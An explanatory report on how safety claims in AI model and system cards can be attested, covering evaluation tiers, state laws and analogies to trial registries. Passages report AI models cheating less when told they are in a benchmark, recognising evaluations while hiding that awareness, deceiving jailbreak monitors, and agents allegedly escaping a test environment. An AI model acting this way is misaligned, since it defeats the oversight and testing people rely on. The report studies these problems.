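# Tiers of attestation for safety claims in model cards and system cards

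## Safety claims in model cards and system cards, and what can be attested about them

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing what the model is for, how it scored on tests and where it is likely to fail. A system card also covers the safeguards around the model, such as filters that block certain requests. For the most capable models, companies also use these documents to report tests for dangerous abilities and explain why they think a model is fit for release. A safety claim is a published statement that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release, or a test result that the developer offers to support such a statement. Readers often cannot tell whether a claim is based on a test that the company ran and graded itself, a check by outsiders, or a record that a stranger could verify.

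Margaret Mitchell and colleagues developed the model card in 2019, while she was at Google. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the card became a text file stored alongside a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site as of January 2026. All but two had a card of some kind, and 376 had fields on safety. The content was often just a general warning that the model may produce harmful output, with no test procedure and no account of failures the developer had seen. How much a card contained depended largely on which company wrote it, and the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation.

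System cards came later; OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. They cover more than the model, which matters because a company can release one model under several sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, 5.1, also covers both as two configurations of one model. A claim that the public cannot easily get help with a cyberattack is therefore about Fable with its safeguards on, and testing the model without them would not settle it.

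Some of this disclosure is now mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose safety risks for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a 2025 Californian law requires the same above 10²⁶.

### Internal and outside results in recent cards

The card for version 5.2, which Anthropic published on 9 November 2026, mostly reports the company's own tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order, covering danger thresholds, cybersecurity, safeguards, alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended) and the model's welfare. Outside work has its own numbered subsections among the internal ones. The chapter on danger thresholds includes a report by the evaluation organisation METR, and the chapter on alignment includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

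METR (2026) assessed how far Mythos 5.2 could carry out AI research. METR worked under an unpaid agreement, with API access to the model and some further information from Anthropic. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. The observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before release, and concern an early snapshot of the model. METR judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

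For the preceding version, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days of access. So a passage that carries an outside body's name can rest largely on the developer's numbers. METR discloses this, but a reader who sees only that METR evaluated the model would not guess it.

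The internal results raise a different difficulty. Mowshowitz did not dispute Anthropic's measurements, but he questioned how the company got from them to its verdicts. To study biological threats, Anthropic had teams work on set scenarios with the help of Mythos 5.2, and graders marked their reports. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, the graders estimated that the same work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its second biological threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked the company to say what higher number would have crossed it. He disagreed with a similar decision about the model's autonomy, and pointed to a separate METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

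OpenAI makes a comparative safety claim about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In its overview of the safety results, OpenAI describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests used for the comparison came from real use and from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its failures. A model that is safer than an earlier one can still be some way from safe enough, so a reader needs to know how GPT-5.6 Sol did to learn much about GPT-6 Astra from the comparison.

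Cards also change after publication, so a citation without a date may refer to text that has since been revised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the card's alignment section, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting listed for Fable's best result on Vending-Bench, one of the card's benchmarks. It also noted that CAIS (the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation) had contributed to a virology evaluation. Anthropic logged these small changes openly, but for the first two days the card did not disclose that an outside body had contributed to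 that evaluation.

### The three proposed tiers

The proposal is to label each claim by its backing. A self-reported result is one that the developer produced and published with no outside check. In a third-party reproduction, an outside body reruns the developer's test and gets the same result within an agreed margin. A cryptographically anchored result is tied to a particular model, test and record by hashes, signatures, hardware attestation or a mathematical proof, so that other people can check the link.

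A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file using that key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed exactly that file. Both methods work whether or not the file's contents are accurate.

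Labels of this kind rest on attestations. An attestation is a statement by an identified party, or a record signed by a machine, that vouches for a specific fact about a claim. A single label tends to hide which fact that is. For example, METR's work on Mythos 5.2 does not clearly fit any of the three tiers, because it was an independent evaluation using tasks METR chose, not a rerun of Anthropic's tests. It is also doubtful that the tiers form a ranking, since a company could carefully hash and sign a bad test, and an outside laboratory could repeat a good one without cryptography.

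### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company reports in a system card that its model complied with 8 of 400 harmful requests, or 2% (95% interval about 1.0 to 3.9%), which is below the company's limit of 5%.

That sentence has four parts. The model tested is the set of weights, along with any safeguards, that actually received the requests. The procedure includes the 400 requests, the settings, the number of attempts per request and the rule a human or machine judge used to decide whether an answer counted as compliance. The result is 8 in 400, with its interval. The conclusion is that the rate is below the limit and, by implication, that the model is safe enough in this respect to release.

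The interval deals only with sampling error. With n = 400 requests, an observed rate p = 0.02 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the two ends as

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

which comes to 0.0102 and 0.0390. The upper end is below 0.05, so the luck of the draw is a poor explanation for the pass. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a run of 400 requests would produce 8 or fewer compliances about once in 600 runs. But the formula treats the requests as independent draws from the kind of request that matters. If the company wrote 40 requests and reworded each one ten ways, the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. And if people who want to misuse the model write quite differently, the interval has little bearing on them.

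"8 of 400" is a descriptive claim that reports a score, while "safe enough" is a normative claim that compares the score with a standard, here the 5% limit. Somebody at the company had to decide that up to one harmful answer in twenty was tolerable. Another laboratory can repeat the count, but it can only agree or disagree with the limit.

In practice, the same number can be descriptive or normative depending on how it is used. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, offer a working rule for papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A claim is normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to argue for a decision to deploy, that a threshold has been crossed or that safeguards are adequate. By that rule, the 8 in 400 would be descriptive in an appendix where nothing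 was concluded from it, but part of a normative claim if it appeared with the words "below our limit".

### Five types of claim, and whether the weightiest are the least reproducible

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims about the most capable models into five types. For each type, they list what an outsider would need to evaluate the claim and what developers typically leave out.

| Type of claim | Example | Needed to evaluate it | Typically missing |
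|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on the HarmBench test | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, scoring rubric | Prompts, instructions to raters, reasons for the threshold |
| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% against the base model | Training configuration, reward model, evaluation code, base checkpoint | Reward model and evaluation code |
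| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no added help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a threshold | Protocol, threshold and its rationale, scope of the test set | Protocol and rationale |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of variants of a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat safeguards) | Jailbreak set, the written principles used in training, rubric, checkpoint | Jailbreak set and rubric |
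| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method, independent access |

The invented claim is a harmlessness evaluation. If the company behaved typically, it would print the 2% and keep back the 400 requests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues generalize from this pattern to what they call an evidential inversion. They argue that researchers in most of machine learning expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but that this relationship is often reversed in frontier safety. The least consequential claim in their ranking is a result on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, for which the code, weights and test set are public. General capability benchmarks come next, often with public prompts. For safety evaluations, readers get a summary statistic; for red-team exercises, some prose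 without a protocol; and for conclusions about systemic risk, no traceable method. The paper proposes graded disclosure, with confidential disclosure where publication would be dangerous.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40. The weighted average for flagship developers had fallen nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for disclosing information about their models. No developer adequately reported train–test overlap, or how much of a test had already appeared in the training data.

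Disclosure is poor and, on these figures, got worse, but this does not establish an inversion. That would require scoring individual claims and sorting them by consequence, whereas the Index averages are scores for companies. The finding on train–test overlap even fits the thesis slightly badly, because overlap also makes ordinary capability scores unreliable, and those are near the harmless end of the ranking. The Index also cannot serve as an independent test of Vishwarupe and colleagues' ratings of how reproducible each type of claim is, because they drew on it to make those ratings.

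The ranking is also flawed because it mixes results a laboratory can rerun with conclusions it can only argue about, such as those on systemic risk. Part of the drop in reproducibility at the systemic-risk end would therefore remain even if companies published everything they had.

Chae and colleagues' Hugging Face survey found no meaningful relation between a model's downloads and the number of safety terms in its card. This is only a rough check on whether secrecy grows with how consequential a model is, because downloads are a weak proxy for consequence and a count of safety terms is a weak measure of whether anyone could repeat a test. The weightiest claims about frontier models are also among those that companies let outsiders examine. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was evaluated by AISI and another outside group, and Vishwarupe and colleagues treat it as the most cooperative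 disclosure now observable. Even so, they write, key parts of the risk report remained redacted and third parties still could not reproduce the safety claims.

The thesis seems most plausible for tests of whether a model can help with weapons, where a published protocol could assist an attacker. It is unproven as a general rule. To test it fairly, researchers could sample cards, have raters judge how consequential each claim is before seeing its evidence, and then count how many of the materials in the table's third column the developer had released.

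### Five properties that can be attested

For the claim of 8 in 400, "reproducible" covers five properties: identity, integrity, execution, completeness and validity. The claim can fail on any one of them while the other four hold.

**Identity** means that the right model was tested. Suppose the company ran its 400 requests in September on a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), then trained the model further and released it in November. The count is true, but customers are using a different model. METR's evaluation of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 openly left a gap of this kind. The gap may be harmless, since later training can make a model safer as easily as less safe, but the September figure alone can't show whether it is. Identity also covers safeguards. A refusal rate measured on Fable with its filters is no evidence about Mythos, even though the weights are the same. The labels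 on results can also be wrong, as they were on Anthropic's figures in June.

**Integrity** means that the record is unaltered. Suppose the log of the run contains 28 compliances, or 7%, but someone drops the 2 when retyping the table for the card, or changes 20 verdicts in the log itself. Either way, the card reports 8 compliances, a comfortable pass, when the test found a failure. If the company had published a hash of the log on the day of the run, an outsider who later received the log could detect the changed verdicts, and could compare the original log with the card to catch the typing error. The hash has to be computed before any tampering, because one computed afterward will match the altered log.

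**Execution** means that the company ran the test as it described it. For example, 30 of the 400 requests might time out, and the script might count them as refusals. The model would be the right one and the log unaltered, but the run would be faulty. If the model complied with 8 of the 370 requests it answered, the rate would be 2.2%, close to the 2% calculated from all 400. But nobody would know how it would have responded to the other 30, and if it had complied with all of them, the rate would be 38 in 400, or 9.5%. Execution also covers errors of description. Anthropic's June correction replaced "max effort" with "high effort" for a benchmark result, so anyone who had tried to repeat the result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

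**Completeness** means that the developer reports all the relevant results. Suppose the company put the same 400 requests to the model twice, once plainly and once inside a role-play story. It counted 8 compliances (2%) the first way and 31 (7.75%) the second, and published only the 8. The card is accurate but incomplete. Repeating a single test until it gave a similarly low score would take much longer than choosing between two conditions, which takes an afternoon. At a true rate of 5%, the company would need hundreds of runs before it could expect a score as low as 8. Omissions like this are hard to catch from the published record because nothing in the reported run shows that another run took place.

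**Validity** means that the test supports the conclusion. The 400 requests might be cruder than anything a determined attacker would send. The judge might be easy to fool. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and others in which models gave strategically dishonest answers that deceived every output-based jailbreak monitor tested. The model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested.

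That last possibility has become a practical concern. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading what a model writes may not reveal that it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports a wider trend from the institute's pre-deployment testing: several of the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening. Such a monitor is typically a second AI model that reviews the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them.

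A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the 2% only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic has examined part of this question. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, recounts from the Mythos 5.2 card that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. In 43% of them the score was 6 or higher, which means that the readings tied awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 2% would be too low if the model refuses more readily when it suspects a test, and too high if it complies because it takes the request for a harmless exercise.

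*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In a task built to tempt it to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and it measured cheating on a task rather than compliance with harmful requests. If compliance did shift in the same proportion, a measured 2% would correspond to almost 10% in ordinary use, twice the invented company's limit. A hash of the log would not expose the problem. An outside laboratory that reran the 400 requests might not expose it either, because the model could recognise the test again, and the laboratory would then get the same 8 in 400 and report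 a successful reproduction.

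## Results the developer reports itself

Most numbers in a system card are self-reported, as is the invented company's 8 in 400. Even without an outside check, readers can have some reason to believe such a number if publishing a false one would be risky for the company. The risk depends on how likely someone is to notice and what the company would then lose.

Outsiders are more likely to notice a false result if the developer reports it in detail they can use. A card stating that a model "rarely helps with harmful requests" is almost impossible to contradict. If the card instead says the model helped with 8 of 400 harmful requests, names the released version, and publishes the requests, settings and marking rule, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. If they counted 28, the company would have to explain the difference. If the requests stay private, the company can falsify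 the figure with about as little risk of being caught as if it had written "rarely".

A named signatory has a personal reason to ask hard questions before publication. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. An executive who had to sign for the 2% on similar terms would probably want to know how the script had counted requests that timed out. The signature matters because the signer is liable, but liability can also work without a signature if the company itself is penalized for false statements.

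### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report must cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". They must separately publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set danger thresholds and use third parties to assess risk.

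The requirement on third parties is easy to meet. A developer that involved no evaluators can comply by saying so. One that did involve them can name them without explaining whether they reran the developer's tests, chose their own tests or worked from the developer's scores, as METR largely did for version 5.1 of Anthropic's model. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can leave out the prompts, settings and marking rules that a reader would need to catch a false result. It can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

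SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in one incident, contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, by helping with weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight or escaping control. Misreporting the refusal rate would probably come under the law if the 400 requests were about making pathogens, but probably not if they were about tax fraud.

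Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only large developers are liable. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the leading laboratories. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

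The law's protection of employees may matter more than the fine. Staff responsible for handling serious risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the law bars the developer from retaliating. If only the company has seen a result, these employees are often the only people who could know that it is false.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced much of the text with that of California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The passages on transparency reports, third-party evaluators, false statements and good faith in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, match California's almost word for word.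 As in California, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, but in New York it rises to $3 million for later ones.

Earlier drafts of the California and New York laws would have given readers more evidence for judging developers' claims. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent third-party audits in California's SB 53 as it stood in August 2025, but the enacted law has no such section. A March 2025 New York State Senate text required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, a duty missing from the transparency section of the amended act. SB 53 does not require anyone to sign for a report's accuracy. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, but these contacts handle inquiries from the authorities.

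According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 is meant to have companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. So far, the state trusts these claims more than it verifies them. The attorney general can sue, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but the act gives no agency the job of rerunning a developer's tests. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

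A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that liability for misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. This is less of a problem for large developers, which have to publish their summaries. But they can still choose vague wording, which makes it hard to show that they broke a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI pointed to the model's safety report, where it had tried to clarify what it meant.

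### Enforcement against false or unsupported claims

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under its general statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, plus restitution and the surrender of profits, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The court has not yet tested these allegations.

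The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, has already finished a case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, little better than chance. It also alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to work well only on academic writing. Workado may therefore have taken a figure that was fair for academic writing and applied it to all text.

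The FTC did not have to show that Workado had lied. The Federal Register notice (2025) describes the company's accuracy claim as false or misleading, or as unsubstantiated when made. The FTC announced that its final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of such a product unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence. The law firm Benesch notes that Workado paid no fine.

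A substantiation rule like this would suit system cards better than a ban on false claims alone, because a regulator could ask for the log behind the 2% without first showing that the number was wrong. The FTC is still willing to act on deceptive claims about AI, but another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), reports that the agency has cut back on cases over what AI products can do.

### OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores for o3

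The best-known gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems built by the research institute Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, when other models solved less than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and found that it solved about 10%.

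OpenAI and Epoch had tested different versions of the model. OpenAI's December model was a pre-release version, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Dataconomy reports that the public version was tuned for chat and product use and ran with less computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said at the announcement that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could do a lot of computation on each problem. Epoch also thought its testing set-up probably differed from OpenAI's, and it used a newer set of 290 problems, whereas OpenAI had used 180.

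The new problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems means o3 solved 29. If the newer set contains the older one, and all 29 came from the original 180, o3 would have solved 16% of those, still well short of 25%. The rest of the gap would have to come from the model version, the computing power, the set-up or chance.

OpenAI's published results in December included a lower bound that matched Epoch's score, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, but Chen quoted the higher number on the livestream. Epoch also had ties to OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions and has the problems and solutions for all but 50. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public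 learned of OpenAI's funding only on the day of the o3 announcement.

The scores are now out of date. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026.

A developer promoting its model's mathematical ability has reason to give the model as much computing power as it can, whereas one arguing that its model is too weak to help build a weapon benefits from a modest test set-up. If FrontierMath had measured a dangerous skill and the limit had been 15%, the public o3 would have passed with 10%, while the version with more computing power would have failed with 25%.

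*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined many models on Chatbot Arena, which ranks them by users' votes. A few companies had been able to test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Luck alone can raise a score chosen this way. If 27 equally good versions each receive a score with some random error, the highest will on average be about two standard errors above their true level. The published score can therefore overstate the model's performance even if each test was recorded accurately. To find out how often developers' figures are too high, outsiders would need to rerun a random sample of published results at the developers' own settings.

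### The secure-software form for federal suppliers

Companies that sold software to the US government had to self-report formally. An executive order of May 2021 led the standards agency NIST to issue guidance on developing software securely. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told federal agencies to obtain attestations from suppliers that they followed it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) explains. MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements* dates the approval of a common form to March 2024. The supplier's chief executive or a delegate signed the form, and a deliberately false answer could be a federal crime. Suppliers gave little detail, attesting only that they followed the security practices the form listed.

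OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In a memorandum quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), OMB called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and complained that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also said that the policy had neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from developing requirements to suit their own needs. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach. Agencies can still use the form, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The administration had already abandoned a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, which Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) says many in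 industry took as a sign that OMB would withdraw the requirement.

Steve Lipner, who heads the industry group SAFECode, disputes the complaint about burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He writes that his group had not found the form especially burdensome, since any company with a mature security programme would produce the evidence anyway. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's guidance.

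OMB cited cost and poor fit as its reasons for the withdrawal, and did not cite any finding that suppliers had signed falsely. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether suppliers were honest. A more basic weakness was that a careless supplier could sign with little risk, because nobody was likely to check. Without asking for more information, an agency could not distinguish that supplier's form from one signed by a careful company that met the standard.

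### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

US Department of Defense contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information must meet 110 security requirements, and since late 2020 they have had to score their own compliance. A contractor starts at 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it misses, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Before that, a contractor mostly accepted the requirements when it signed a contract. The department's inspector general audited a group of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements, including basic ones such as using multifactor authentication and enforcing strong passwords.

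Scoring did not fix this. The contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it the correct score was −142. MORSECORP did not update its score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. It agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million, the Justice Department announced. Georgia Tech agreed the same year to pay $875,000 to settle a case. The government alleged, among other things, that it had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that would never hold the military's data. That would be a failure of identity, in the terms used for the 8 in 400, because the score belonged to a system that no contract used. Prosecutors pursue the bad cases, so these two do not give an error rate for contractors in general.

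Both cases came under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. Although that is a much stronger threat than SB 53's capped fine, MORSECORP's score still went uncorrected for more than two years.

The department has since moved towards outside assessment. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began to appear in contracts in November 2025. A senior official at each contractor must now affirm compliance every year. Contractors with the most sensitive information must be assessed by the government. Under the schedule, contractors in the tier below would usually need an assessment by an accredited outside firm from 10 November 2026. The department expected nearly two-thirds of contractors to keep assessing themselves, because they handle only basic contract information.

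### Dishonesty, honest error and selective reporting

MORSECORP's score was wrong from the start, but for the first 18 months the company may simply have been mistaken. It was warned in July 2022 and left the score in place for another 11 months. An outsider who looked only at the two scores could not have told whether the company was mistaken or concealing the error.

Liability can deter a company from publishing a number it knows to be false. It does much less to prevent mistakes the company has not noticed, and SB 53 exempts those if the statement was reasonable. Companies can better address honest errors by publishing enough detail for others to find them and by issuing dated corrections, like the one Anthropic made to its effort setting in June. Heavy penalties for such errors would mostly discourage companies from publishing corrections.

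Selective reporting is harder to deal with. Xinhua reports that California's complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even if all 27 accounts were accurate, a reader would have badly underestimated how often this happened. The word "misleading" in SB 53 probably covers some omissions of this kind, but a prosecutor first has to learn that the missing results exist. Medical researchers faced the same problem with unpublished trials and responded by registering trials in advance.

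A signature could also help if it covered completeness as well as accuracy. Suppose an executive at the invented company had to certify that the card reported every run of the 400 requests. If the company then published the 2% but left out the 7.75% from the role-play version, the executive would have signed a false statement.

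## Registering tests in advance: clinical trial registries

Outsiders have to take the company's word that a card reports every run, even if an executive has signed it. A laboratory that reran the invented company's 400 plain requests would learn nothing about the role-play version. To notice a missing result, outsiders need a list of tests written before anyone knew the results. Medical researchers have kept such lists, called trial registries, on a large scale since the early 2000s.

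### How researchers register a trial

The US National Library of Medicine runs the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor (the company, university or other body responsible for the trial) fills in a public form. The form describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part, where it will take place, and which outcomes it will measure. The primary outcome is the measurement the researchers intend to judge the treatment by, such as deaths from any cause within five years. Secondary outcomes are the other measurements they plan to report.

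The sponsor can amend the entry later, but the registry keeps every earlier version with its date. If a sponsor changes the outcome measure from deaths to cholesterol levels a month before publication, anyone can see the change.

A sponsor covered by US law must then enter the results within a year of taking the last measurement for the primary outcome, whether or not a journal has accepted a paper. Library staff check entries for missing units, vague outcomes and patient numbers that don't add up, and send faulty ones back. They do not inspect patients' records or redo the analysis, and the site carries a warning that a listing is not an endorsement.

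Journals gave researchers their first strong reason to register. Since 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish it in a member journal, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* A 2007 US law added a legal duty to report results, at first only for products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. A rule in force since January 2017 extended that duty to unapproved products and required sponsors to post their full protocols. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that in February 2020 a federal court held that the duty also applied retroactively to trials from 2007 to 2017.

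The law allows later registration than the editors do. The National Law Review reports that sponsors have until 21 days after the first person enrols to register a trial, and can face fines of up to $10,000 a day for breaking the rules.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files and in print

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem", researchers' habit of publishing positive results and leaving the rest in a drawer. The problem is hard to measure without access to the unpublished results. The FDA has that access for drugs sold in the United States, because companies seeking approval must submit their failed trials along with the successful ones.

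*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with reports in medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
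| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) positive. The drugs looked 32% more effective overall in the published data than in the full data, and the difference for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had held papers back or journals had rejected them.

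A careful reader with access to the data might have caught the 11 trials whose results became positive when published. Nobody could have found the other 22 by checking published articles, because no article reported them. The invented company's missing 7.75% is the same kind of omission as those 22 trials.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) studied newer antidepressants in a follow-up under the same title. Journals had published all 15 positive trials with conclusions that agreed with the FDA's, but only 7 of the 15 negative ones, which is still much better than the 3 of 36 in the earlier study. Registration may have contributed to the improvement, but sponsors and journals faced other pressure to be open over the same years, and 15 negative trials is a small sample.

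### Positive results before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing outcomes after seeing their data, registration should make positive results rarer. A trial that measures ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one statistically significant difference. Naming a single primary outcome in advance cuts that chance to 5%.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference this large would occur about once in 2,000 comparisons.

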